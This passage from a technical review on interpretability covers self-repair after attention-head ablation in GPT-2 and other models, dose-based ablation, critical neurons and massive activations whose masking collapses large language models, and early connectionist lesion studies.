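self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

where the logit is that of the correct next token. If a head adds 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

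Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. It ranged from almost none to more than the head's own effect, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms that contribute to self-repair and concluded that it is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

One is *normalisation*. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. A head that promotes the right answer usually points in much the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. The divisor falls from S to S′, which enlarges everything that remains:

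Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Here ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's effect, even though no other head or neuron changes its output. This happens in practice in Pythia-1B. Its last-layer heads have no attention or MLP block after them, yet removing some of them did less damage than expected from their direct effects.

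The results here also depend on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most, S/S′ was above 1 for 91% of tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in that model, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit, although the head had been promoting that token.

The other mechanism is *anti-erasure*, in which removing a head also removes something that opposed it. Suppose a head adds x to a logit, and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts 0.7x. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. By the definition above, the model has repaired 0.7x. But the head's net effect was always 0.3x, which the removal measures correctly. This counts as repair only if the head's direct effect is taken as its true importance.

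Only a few neurons make up for much of a removed head's effect on any given token, and which neurons do so changes with the text. In over 40% of the tokens studied in Llama-7B, a single neuron among the 11,008 in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. When a head was removed from Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most in more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons also shifted slightly, but their shifts largely cancelled out.

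The *iterative inference hypothesis*, a more speculative idea in the paper, could explain why backup heads exist. It holds that each layer improves on the current guess and that several heads can do the same job. The first head to do the job also leaves a signal that it is done. If that head is removed, the signal is missing and a later head does the job. Two observations about GPT-2's backup heads fit this idea. They move names in ordinary text, and they start doing so in the name task when given the residual stream that the name-movers normally read. However, Rushing and Nanda saw little sign of self-repair for induction heads or the heads that feed them, so the hypothesis cannot cover every kind of head.

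### Searching for backups after the damage

Removing heads one at a time from the intact GPT-2 is a poor way to find its backups. A tiny network shows why. Let its output be

q + (1 − q)b

where q is 1 if the primary path is working and 0 if it is not, and b is the activation of a backup, normally 1. A further unit n is also active but has no connection to the output. While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever b does. Removing b does no damage, and the derivative of the output with respect to b is zero. Both are equally true of n. Once q is 0, the output equals b, and removing b destroys it.

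Conditional co-ablation, published in July 2026, therefore measures each unit twice. The researcher first supplies a primary set S, such as the three name-movers. For every other unit u, the score is

score(u) = V(u, with S removed) − V(u, with S in place)

V(u) measures how far the logits move when u is removed. It is the variance of the logit changes across the whole vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probability for each token and averaged over prompts. The variance ignores any equal shift in all the logits, since such a shift leaves the probabilities unchanged. Some heads have large effects whether or not the primary set S is working, so the method subtracts u's effect with S intact from its effect with S removed. The difference between the two sets of logit changes also equals the sum of all interactions that link u to members of S, from pairs upwards, so the method captures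 high-order interactions without testing every subset. For the 141 remaining heads of GPT-2, it takes 283 runs over the prompts in addition to the intact run.

The developers tested whether the score could pick out the eight documented backups. They measured this by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head.

| Ranking of the 141 heads | Score |
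|---|---|
| Damage from removing each head alone | 0.603 |
| Best derivative-based estimate in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of each head once the name-movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth in that effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

A general response to damage would not explain the result. The developers searched 5,000 sets of three heads and chose the 16 sets that best matched the name-movers in the damage they caused, the distance they moved the logits, and their average depth. When these sets served as the primary set, the average score fell to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The ranking is weaker at the top, where only four of the first eight heads are documented backups. The documented list may be incomplete, since it includes only heads that earlier researchers had noticed.

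The backup heads are also easier to find in the intact model than one would expect from the tiny network. Ranking heads by how closely their output strength rises and falls with that of the name-movers scores 0.93, and ranking them by how much they attend to the right name scores 0.96. Neither ranking requires removing anything, though the second requires knowing what the heads do. The argument about dormant backups applies to measurements of a unit's own activation, derivative and damage, but not to every observation of an intact network.

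Testing the new method against these labels is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups partly by removing the name-movers, much as the new method does. To avoid this, the developers made a second list from the intact model alone, choosing heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little. Three of the five heads on this list were documented backups. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on the list, compared with 0.444 for single removals.

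A head whose effect grows after a removal does not necessarily make up for the loss. To test whether the backups did, the developers removed the name-movers and held the eight backups at their normal outputs. This lowered the margin by 0.57 more than removing the name-movers alone. When the backups were free to respond, their direct contribution had grown by 1.11, about twice as much, so other components probably made up for part of the missing response.

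The developers also checked whether the selected heads complete the circuit. An incomplete circuit reacts differently from the whole model when the name-movers are removed, and the size of that difference is its *incompleteness*. Adding the method's top eight heads to the primary circuit lowered incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads gave 0.50. The simpler ranking by effect after removal lowered it further, to 0.18, but deleting the heads it chose matched the results of deleting the real backups less closely.

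Evidence from outside this circuit is weaker. In eleven of twelve tests, which covered four kinds of head, the score agreed in direction with repair measured by freezing, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the developers removed four induction heads together with ten heads that the method had chosen. Removing the chosen heads always added more damage than removing random ones, but in three of the models, removing the next ten induction heads instead added even more.

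### Every removal as a dose

A single ablation tests only one level of damage, so it cannot distinguish a backup that switches on at some level of damage from one that responds in proportion. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the choice of method has made self-repair look more mysterious than it is. They asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the attribute it asserted.

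In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried 53% to 57% of the verdict, measured by how much of the margin between "true" and "false" disappeared when those neurons took their values from the partner statement. They call these neurons the *core*. Let a be a core neuron's activation on the statement and a′ its activation on the partner. They then set the neuron to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ, with m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a

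The number λ is the *dose*. At λ = 1 the neuron behaves normally. At λ = 0 its value is halfway between its values for the two statements, so it no longer distinguishes them. At λ = −1 it takes its value for the partner statement, which reverses its signal.

Every fixed replacement value v corresponds to a dose, λ = 2(m − v)/Δ. Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Replacing it with the mean, 4, gives a dose of 0 on both. Replacing it with zero gives −2 on the true statement, which more than reverses the neuron's normal signal, and +2 on the false statement, which doubles it. The same replacement therefore has opposite effects on the two statements. If a response depends on the dose, it will also vary from prompt to prompt under conventional ablation, which might explain some of the noise in earlier studies. Ahmad and colleagues did not reanalyse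 those studies. The scale also requires a matched partner for every prompt, which ordinary text does not provide.

They next measured how other parts of the model responded. Their units were *directions*: single neurons, single channels of a head's output, or fixed combinations of these. With the core held at dose λ, they replaced a direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, whose core was held at the mirror-image dose. The resulting fall in the verdict margin is the direction's contribution E. It is positive if the direction supports the correct verdict and negative if it opposes it. For doses between −1 and 1, they propose the law

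E = own + γλ

where γ is the strength of the direction's coupling to the core. The constant *own* is what the direction contributes when the core's signal is zero, and it may differ between true and false statements. If γ is negative, the direction contributes more as the core weakens, and they call it a *counterweight*. If γ is positive, it loses strength along with the core, and they call it a *relay*.

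One counterweight is a neuron in the last layer of Mistral-7B. Its contribution, summed over the true and the false statement, was −1.52 in the intact model and +0.07 at λ = −1. Linear interpolation gives about −0.72 at λ = 0, so with the core's signal removed, the neuron would still oppose the right answer, but about half as strongly. The model would therefore do better than if the neuron still opposed it at full strength, and a removal experiment would count the difference as repair. At larger reversals the neuron's contribution levelled off at about +3.2, so the linear estimate holds only over a limited range.

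Of the 81 directions the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio is weak evidence about language models in general, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words connected with truth and falsehood. They chose them from the weights alone, before removing anything, so they did not pick directions for seeming to compensate.

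To test the law, they fitted each line at doses λ of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the responses at 0.5 and −0.5. The median error was 9% of a direction's range of responses, and the predictions explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. This rules out an erratic response, but it is a weak test against a switch. For example, a backup might do nothing until λ falls to 0, then rise in a straight line to 1 at λ = −1. A line fitted to its values at the three original doses predicts 0.083 at λ = 0.5 and 0.583 at λ = −0.5, while the true values are 0 and 0.5. Both errors are about 8% of the range, smaller than the median error in the real data. A bend would be easier to detect from the error at λ = 0, where the line would miss by a third of the range.

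Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves could pass their test, and they report that including a quadratic term barely changed γ. But with doses spaced evenly around zero, a quadratic term barely affects the slope even if the response is strongly curved.

The weights give better evidence of a standing connection. The magnitude of γ tended to be larger when the weights a direction uses to read the residual stream aligned with what the core writes into it, with a rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This alignment predicted a direction's contribution in the intact model about equally well, so it shows which directions are strongly connected to the core but not the sign or shape of their response.

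### Three estimates for normalisation

The studies seem to disagree sharply about how much of self-repair is a side effect of normalisation:

| What was removed or changed | What was measured | Share due to normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| One attention head, on ordinary text | Logit of the correct next token | About 30% |
| Three name-movers in GPT-2 | Growth in the backups' effects | About 19% |
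| One or two core neurons, on true/false statements | Change in other directions' contributions | At most 4.5% |

The first figure, 30%, is from Rushing and Nanda, who describe it as a rough indication. They limited each token's value to between 0% and 100% before averaging. They call the 30% a share of the head's direct effect in one place and a share of the self-repair in another, and these quantities differ whenever the repair is incomplete. The second figure comes from a control for conditional co-ablation, in which the backups kept 81% of their growth when the normalisation divisors stayed at their intact values. The third is the upper limit that Ahmad and colleagues report.

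The settings differ enough to explain much of the gap. A whole head writes far more into the residual stream than one neuron, so removing it should shorten the stream more. Giving a neuron its value from a nearly identical sentence is also a milder change than replacing a head's output with one from unrelated text. The choice of measure matters too, because rescaling by 1.02 adds 0.30 to a single logit of 15 but only 0.05 to a margin of 2.57, since both competing logits grow. The low estimate therefore does not refute the high one. A researcher who removes whole heads and records single logits should still expect normalisation to hide part of the damage, and can measure that part by repeating the run with the divisors held fixed.

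### Recruited by damage or released from opposition

The developers of conditional co-ablation describe backups as dormant components that become active when the primary heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues hold that the compensating components were already pulling against the core, and that a removal only releases that pull. Neither account involves a change in the weights. A trained transformer is a fixed function, so its response to damage was in a sense always there. Experiments can test where the accounts differ by measuring whether the response begins with the slightest weakening of the primary heads, and whether the compensating components help or hinder the intact model.

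On the first point, the best evidence for a proportional response in GPT-2 comes from researchers on the other side of the debate, the developers of conditional co-ablation. They also reduced the name-movers' output in steps and measured the extra damage from removing a backup at each step. The average damage was 0.047 with the name-movers at full strength, then 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 with their output reduced by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The increases are almost equal, with no sign of a threshold. But averaging over eight heads and many sentences can hide sudden changes, as it can in collapse curves.

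The name-completion circuit does not fit the idea of released opposition very well. Removing the eight backups from the intact model lowers the margin by 0.30, so as a group they help even before anything else is removed. Ahmad and colleagues report that seven of the ten heads they could test in this circuit follow their law, all seven with negative slopes. By their definition, a head with a negative slope is a counterweight, but it need not oppose the answer. The backups' direct contribution is 0.57 before the name-movers are removed and 1.68 after. If removal counts as a dose of 0 and the response is a straight line, these values give own = 1.68 and γ = −1.11. Such a group follows the law and supports the right answer at every dose from 1 to −1.

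Released opposition better describes the Mistral neuron, the late MLP layers in the Chinchilla model, and the anti-erasure neurons. It may also describe the other 133 heads of GPT-2, whose combined contribution went from negative to positive. Both kinds of compensation probably occur in the same circuit. Freezing a component cannot distinguish them, because holding it at its normal output prevents it both from contributing more and from opposing less.

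An experiment that could separate the accounts would vary the name-movers' signal in small steps and go above its normal strength as well as below it. Ahmad and colleagues used no dose above 1, and the partial removals in GPT-2 also went only downwards. The predictions differ most close to the intact state:

| Name-movers' signal | If damage recruits the backup | If the coupling is always active |
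|---|---|---|
| 20% stronger than normal | No change in the backup | The backup contributes less |
| Normal | Starting point | Starting point |
| 10% weaker | No change unless the threshold is very close | The backup contributes slightly more |
| Removed | Large rise | Large rise |

The researcher would have to record each backup on each sentence and keep the normalisation divisors fixed so that rescaling is not mistaken for a response. Large increases would push the model outside its usual range, so the researcher could check the results against sentences on which the name-movers are naturally stronger or weaker. Removing each backup from the otherwise intact model, with all later components frozen, would then show whether it had been directly helping or opposing the answer. A backup that stays constant when the name-movers are scaled above their normal strength, but changes when they are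 scaled below it, would be a case of recruitment, even if the average over all eight heads were perfectly linear.

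## Large models that fail when a few neurons are removed

Removing the three name-mover heads lowered GPT-2's margin by only about a tenth, because other heads made up for most of the loss. Yet much larger models can stop producing language after losing three or four neurons. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) found small sets of critical neurons in all 21 models they tested, which had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, and concluded that these neurons control core language processing. Experiments on unusually large activations suggest another explanation. Setting the neurons to zero may remove a large, nearly constant signal that the rest of the model needs whatever the text is about.

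### Ranking by noise, then masking in order

The search has two stages. Qin and colleagues first add random noise to the numerical representation of a short text, 100 times, and measure how far each neuron's activation moves on average:

importance of neuron s = mean of |aₛ(x) − aₛ(x + noise)|

They then set the top-ranked neuron to zero, then the top two, and so on, until perplexity rises at least tenfold. The search needs only one passage of 30 tokens. In one model with 70 billion parameters, 16 other passages in five languages led to the same three neurons.

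Most of the critical neurons are in the MLP blocks of the first and last few layers. In these models, an MLP block expands a token's vector into a longer list of hidden activations. A weight matrix called the *down-projection* then turns that list back into a vector, which the block adds to the residual stream. Qin and colleagues count each coordinate of this output vector as a neuron, so masking a neuron stops the block from writing to the matching coordinate of the stream.

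| Model | Neurons masked | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3 | 7.86 | 22,100 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 17.74 | 1,580,000 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3,860,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23 | 61.05 | 1,280 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.36 | 807 |
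| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

Gemma-7B accounts for the perplexity rise of up to 20 orders of magnitude that the paper's abstract mentions alongside a 72-billion-parameter model. Qwen2.5-72B's perplexity rose about 2,200-fold. Qwen2.5-32B's rose only 14-fold, and masking even 1,000 neurons did not raise it a hundredfold. Qin and colleagues chose the tenfold threshold partly because a stricter one would have left such models without a result.

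After the removals, three models of 70 or 72 billion parameters scored zero on seven benchmarks. One benchmark was a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, on which guessing would have scored about 10%. The test accepts only answers in a fixed format, so a model that scored zero gave no readable answers. The zero is therefore weaker evidence about what the model still knew. Two of the models answered simple questions with rows of backslashes.

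### A cliff at the last removal

The failure can be sudden, as it was in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Asked "What is the capital of France?" with the first critical neuron masked, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74. Masking the second lowered this to 0.46, though "Paris" was still the most likely token. Masking the third lowered it to 0.000005, and "Paris" fell to 30,698th place. The second removal lowered the log-odds by 1.2 and the third by about 12, so the sudden drop is not just an effect of the probability scale.

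For two smaller models, Qin and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of keeping or masking the four critical neurons:

| Neurons masked | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

The average loss per token, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity, also jumps when the fourth neuron is removed, so the jump is not just an artifact of perplexity's scale. In the 1B model, removing the most harmful three neurons raised the loss by 0.33, while removing all four raised it by 11.4. The four-way interaction accounts for 10.6 of that increase, and no pair has an interaction above 0.04, so tests of single neurons and pairs would have missed the effect.

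Qin and colleagues' results look much more like redundancy than series dependence, since any one of the four neurons is enough to keep the model working. However, they explain the pattern as a tightly coupled circuit in which each neuron depends on the others, which would be series dependence.

### From one large weight to an attention sink

Earlier work had linked similar collapses to extreme values. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Wang and colleagues found that deleting a single weight, which they call a *super weight*, could raise perplexity by three orders of magnitude. Graphcore's summary of the paper, which has the same title, describes finding a super weight by running any prompt, locating the enormous activation it produces, and deleting weights until that activation shrinks. The super weight is not always the largest weight in its matrix. *Super Weights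 in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed the collapse in five models by deleting the weights at the published locations, but deleting weights chosen only for their size had no measurable effect in five others.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an activation *massive* if it is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In Llama-2-7B, the largest was about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. Massive activations appeared only in coordinates 1415 and 2533 of the residual stream, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

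Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how such values arise and what they do:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so each early attention layer applies the same linear map to it in every text. These layers turn its vector toward one particular direction. In Llama-2-7B, 99.65% of the vocabulary produces a massive activation when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can follow a similar path because, in early layers, they attend mostly to themselves.

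2. An early MLP block amplifies that direction. In a few coordinates its output is roughly λ(s·h)², where h is the token's normalised vector, s is the direction and λ is a very large number. Abnormally large weights in the down-projection help to make λ large. For example, *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that hidden neuron 7890 in Llama-2 responds strongly to the first token and passes its activation mainly into a few coordinates, including number 2533.

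3. The residual stream carries the value through the middle layers, because later blocks add only small amounts to it. One or a few blocks near the end add nearly the opposite value, which cancels it.

4. Before each attention layer, normalisation divides the token's vector by its length. The massive coordinates dominate that length, so the other coordinates almost vanish and the vector looks nearly the same in every text.

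5. Each attention head must distribute weights that add up to 1, even when no earlier token is useful. Many heads put most of their weight on this nearly constant token, which makes it an *attention sink*. It contributes very little to their output, so attending to it works almost like switching the head off.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, tested this chain by removing only the first MLP block's contribution to the first token in Llama-3-8B. The massive activation did not form, and the share of heads using the first token as a sink fell from 85–100% to zero. A collapse could therefore begin when heads that normally do almost nothing start mixing in content from other tokens, although this experiment does not show how much of the rise in perplexity comes from that mixing.

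The same chain helps explain why some very small parts matter so much while many larger ones do not. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the first token can be essential to the whole model even if many of the heads that attend to it are expendable. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of expert blocks are similarly important. The layer-1 expert that mattered so much in Mixtral may be one of them.

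This mechanism also shows redundancy. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, removed the coordinates that carry the sink in Pythia-410M. Removing any one of the top three lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015, but removing all three lowered it by 0.08. Removing the four neurons in the small Llama models showed a similar pattern, though the drop there was far steeper.

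Qin and colleagues found that masking the same neurons made related models collapse, including base and instruction-tuned versions. They attribute this to the architecture, but three copies of Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds shared none of their top three coordinates. Together, the two results suggest that a model settles on particular neurons early in training and keeps them through fine-tuning.

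### Zero and the mean

If the model uses the massive activations as a constant, replacing them with their mean should do no harm. In Llama-2-7B, Sun and colleagues zeroed four of the roughly 40,000 activations in the layer's output for a short text. Perplexity became infinite, and average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting the same four to their means instead left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 69%. The massive activations therefore behave like the earlier unit that always outputs 5.

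Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison across many models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
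| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |

Qin and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of the first two models, as well as Gemma-7B, which had by far the largest rise in both studies. The overlap suggests that both groups were disrupting the same signal. Massive activations are not always essential, though. Removing them barely harmed Gemma-2-9B, and Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would collapse.

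The size of the damage also suggests interference, not only missing information. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of 128,256. The damaged Llama-3.2-1B reached nearly 1.6 million, so on average it gave the correct tokens lower probabilities than uniform guessing would. In Li and Janson's terms, this is spoofing on top of deletion. The argument does not apply to models such as Qwen2.5-72B, whose damaged perplexity stayed below its vocabulary size.

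Other results suggest that much of the model's knowledge survives. After researchers deleted the super weights of OLMo-7B, its perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but its accuracy on easy science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. On that test, the model ranks four given answers instead of writing its own. The smaller OLMo-1B's accuracy did fall almost to chance, but *Superweight Surgery* recovered about 93% of its lost performance by training a tiny patch to one row of weights. The patch did not restore the original weight, so the model did not need that exact weight to work.

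A language model can also learn without massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* compared versions of a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. The standard version had a largest activation of 3,818 and a perplexity of 10.1. A version with normalisation arranged differently had a largest activation of 92 and a perplexity of 10.0, and its attention sinks were almost as common. As with other retrained networks, this does not show that a model trained with massive activations would still work if they were removed.

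### The scale-outlier objection

Qin and colleagues argue that their neurons are not merely scale outliers. They repeated the removals at three levels of numerical precision, from 16 to 64 bits, and found that the resulting perplexity barely differed between levels and no invalid numbers appeared. They also removed one normalisation layer at a time from Llama-3.2-1B, and masking the neurons still caused a collapse. These checks rule out rounding errors and overflow as the cause, but they don't rule out scale outliers, because a signal can be large and nearly constant even when it is computed accurately at 64 bits.

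They also report that masking did not change the "RMSNorm value" of any layer. If that value is the size of the vector after normalisation, the result is not very informative, because normalisation fixes the size regardless of the input.

A comparison of rankings is better evidence for their position. Masking up to 1,000 neurons with the largest activations did far less harm than masking the few that the noise test found, so activation size alone did not identify the critical neurons. The noise test still favours neurons with large activations because it measures absolute changes. A shift from 2,500 to 2,400 counts much more than one from 0.2 to 0.4.

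The most informative test multiplied the critical neurons' outputs by different factors:

| Factor | Perplexity, Llama-3.3-70B | Perplexity, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 | 7.90 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| −5 | 189 | 401 |
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |

Qin and colleagues use these results to show that complete masking does the most damage. The size of a neuron's output also seems to matter more than its sign, since reversing the sign does far less harm than setting the output to zero. If the sign carried essential information, reversing it should generally do more harm than removing the neuron, as with the neurons that carried a true-or-false verdict.

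Normalisation explains why a moderate reduction has so little effect. Suppose a token has one coordinate of 1,000 and the rest of its vector has a length of 10. After normalisation, the rest has about 1% of the total length. Halving the large coordinate raises this share to about 2%, while removing the coordinate raises the share to 100%. This example does not explain why the real models collapse between factors of 0.5 and 0.3, since at 0.3 the rest would still have only about 3% of the total length.

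Slightly weakening massive activations may even improve a model's performance. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) masked some of the coordinates that carry these activations into the attention layers of a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. The model's score on a broad knowledge test rose from 53.8% to 54.3%, and it made similarly small gains on several other tests.

Replacing the critical neurons' outputs with their means would test the objection directly, but Qin and colleagues did not do this. The means would have to depend on token position. If a neuron outputs 2,500 at the first of 30 tokens and zero at the others, its overall mean is about 83, which is wrong at every position. Owen and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing only the massive activations, using separate means for the first token and for later tokens. Qin and colleagues left the connection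 with attention sinks to future work.

### Two vision-language models

In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) searched for critical neurons in LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two image-describing models with about 7 billion parameters each. They masked neurons in ranked order until a single step raised perplexity at least tenfold and the text's CLIP score was 22 or lower. The CLIP score measures how well a text matches an image, and random pairs score about 15 to 22.

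| Masked outputs | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Down-projection | 4 | 1,000–14,400 |
| Gate projection, one of the matrices that expand the vector | 5 | 1,200–10,600 |

The ranges cover ten kinds of object. Pictures of trains required the most removals in InstructBLIP, while LLaVA needed the same four or five neurons for every kind.

Both models failed in two stages. When LLaVA described pictures of cars, masking the first four gate neurons gradually lowered its CLIP score from 31 to 21 while perplexity stayed stable. Masking the fifth raised perplexity to almost 3,800 times its original value, and the model produced only end-of-text markers. InstructBLIP declined in the same way over its first 1,100 removals and collapsed at 1,200.

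Lu and colleagues compare the first stage to a speech disorder in which patients still understand language but struggle to produce it. But neither of their measures tests understanding, and a CLIP score of 21 is already at chance level by their own standard. The two stages may appear only because the CLIP score picks up this damage earlier than perplexity does.

Only damage to the language part caused the sudden collapse. When 17% to 30% of LLaVA's image encoder was masked, the model's descriptions no longer matched the pictures, but perplexity rose at most about fourfold.

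The numbers of neurons may differ so much partly because Lu and colleagues ranked the two models' neurons differently, so they don't necessarily mean that InstructBLIP is hundreds of times more robust. Lu and colleagues used activation size alone for LLaVA, but multiplied it by the gradient for InstructBLIP. In Qin and colleagues' comparison, ranking by gradient was a poor way to find critical neurons. Ranking InstructBLIP's neurons by activation size alone would be a simple way to check whether the method matters, since the MLP blocks in the two models' language parts have the same dimensions.

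LLaVA's four down-projection neurons also closely fit the account of massive activations. Two are in layer 1 and two in layer 30, counting from zero. LLaVA-1.5's language model derives from Llama-2-7B, which has two massive coordinates, 1415 and 2533. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* places the MLP blocks that create and cancel their values in those same two layers, and two coordinates in each of two blocks make four neurons. Checking whether the neurons in each layer have those numbers would show whether the match is more than a coincidence.

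### What the search leaves out

Qin and colleagues describe their result as the minimal set of neurons, but their search tests only the top one, top two, top three and so on from a single ranked list. If a collapse requires removing only the neurons ranked 1st, 7th and 45th, the search still returns all 45. The 45 neurons found in Qwen2.5-32B may therefore include many that don't contribute to the collapse.

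Tests of all 16 combinations of the four neurons show that each of the two small Llama models collapses only when all four are removed. Removing some other group of three, or a single neuron lower in the ranking, might still be enough. By the paper's count, Qwen2.5-72B has over 1.1 billion neurons, which form about 2 × 10²⁶ groups of three, far too many to test.

Qin and colleagues needed to mask five neurons to collapse Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but super weights suggest that fewer would be enough in some models. Deleting super weights also collapses the closely related base model, Llama-3-8B. Most models have only one super weight, which feeds a single output coordinate, so masking that coordinate alone might collapse the model.

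Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds a sufficient set of neurons, but not necessarily the smallest one. A partial check would take little compute in either study. Restoring each of the 45 masked neurons in Qwen2.5-32B in turn, with the other 44 still masked, would take 45 runs and show which of them must be masked for the model to collapse.

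## What carries over from small networks to large ones

Three things could carry over from a small network to a large one: the method of removing units, the rules for inferring structure from the damage, and the particular wiring found. The method carries over most easily, because a gate on a unit's output works the same way in a network of any size. However, the number of possible tests soon becomes unmanageable as the network grows. It is less certain that the rules and the wiring carry over. Neuropsychologists were already arguing in the early 1990s about how to infer structure from damage, even with networks small enough to damage in every way they could think of.

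### Two opposite failures

In a *double dissociation*, one lesion spares task 1 and harms task 2, while another lesion does the reverse. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) describes two patients with reading disorders. One read every regular word and every made-up word correctly but only 47% of irregular words. The other read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest made-up ones. Neuropsychologists traditionally explain such a pair by separate *modules*, in this case one that applies spelling rules and one that looks up whole words.

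A single dissociation is weaker evidence, because one task may be harder and fail first under any damage. A double dissociation seems to rule this out, since the network can still perform each task after damage that stops it from performing the other.

In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Bullinaria and Chater (1993) tested the inference on a network with eight inputs, 16 hidden units and eight outputs. The network had to copy its input, but flip the last three bits when the first four were all 1 or all 0. Of the 256 possible inputs, 224 followed the rule and 32 were exceptions. The table gives the share of each group that the network got wrong after the most selective injuries they found.

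| Damage | Errors on the rule | Errors on the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 removed | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Hidden unit 2 removed | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| One input connection cut | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Another input connection cut | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| All weights scaled by one factor | 0.0% | 96.9% |

Cutting the two connections separately produced a double dissociation, even though the network had no built-in modules and a single connection is hardly a module for a rule. Bullinaria and Chater suspected that this happened because the network was too small. It had twice as many hidden units as the task needed, but a few of them still had a large individual influence on the output.

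### Why the exceptions usually fail first

When Bullinaria and Chater repeated the experiment with larger networks in 1995, the double dissociations disappeared. Only single dissociations remained, with damage impairing the exceptions more than the regular items. Bullinaria's explanation is that regular items all push the weights in the same direction during training, so the network learns them sooner and can take more damage before it gets them wrong.

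Suppose an output unit counts as correct if its total input is above 2.2, which gives an activation of 0.9, and suppose the total is 10 for a regular item and 4 for an exception. If the total consists of many small contributions, keeping a random fraction α of the hidden units multiplies the total by about α. The exception fails once α drops below 2.2/4 = 0.55, and the regular item fails below 2.2/10 = 0.22. Random damage that leaves α between those limits breaks only the exception, and no amount of random damage breaks only the regular item.

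In a small network, the same total of 4 might consist of one contribution of 9 and another of −5. Losing the first unit leaves −5 and reverses the answer, while losing the second only strengthens it. Bullinaria therefore measures how evenly a network spreads its work by the ratio

C = (contribution of one unit) / (total input)

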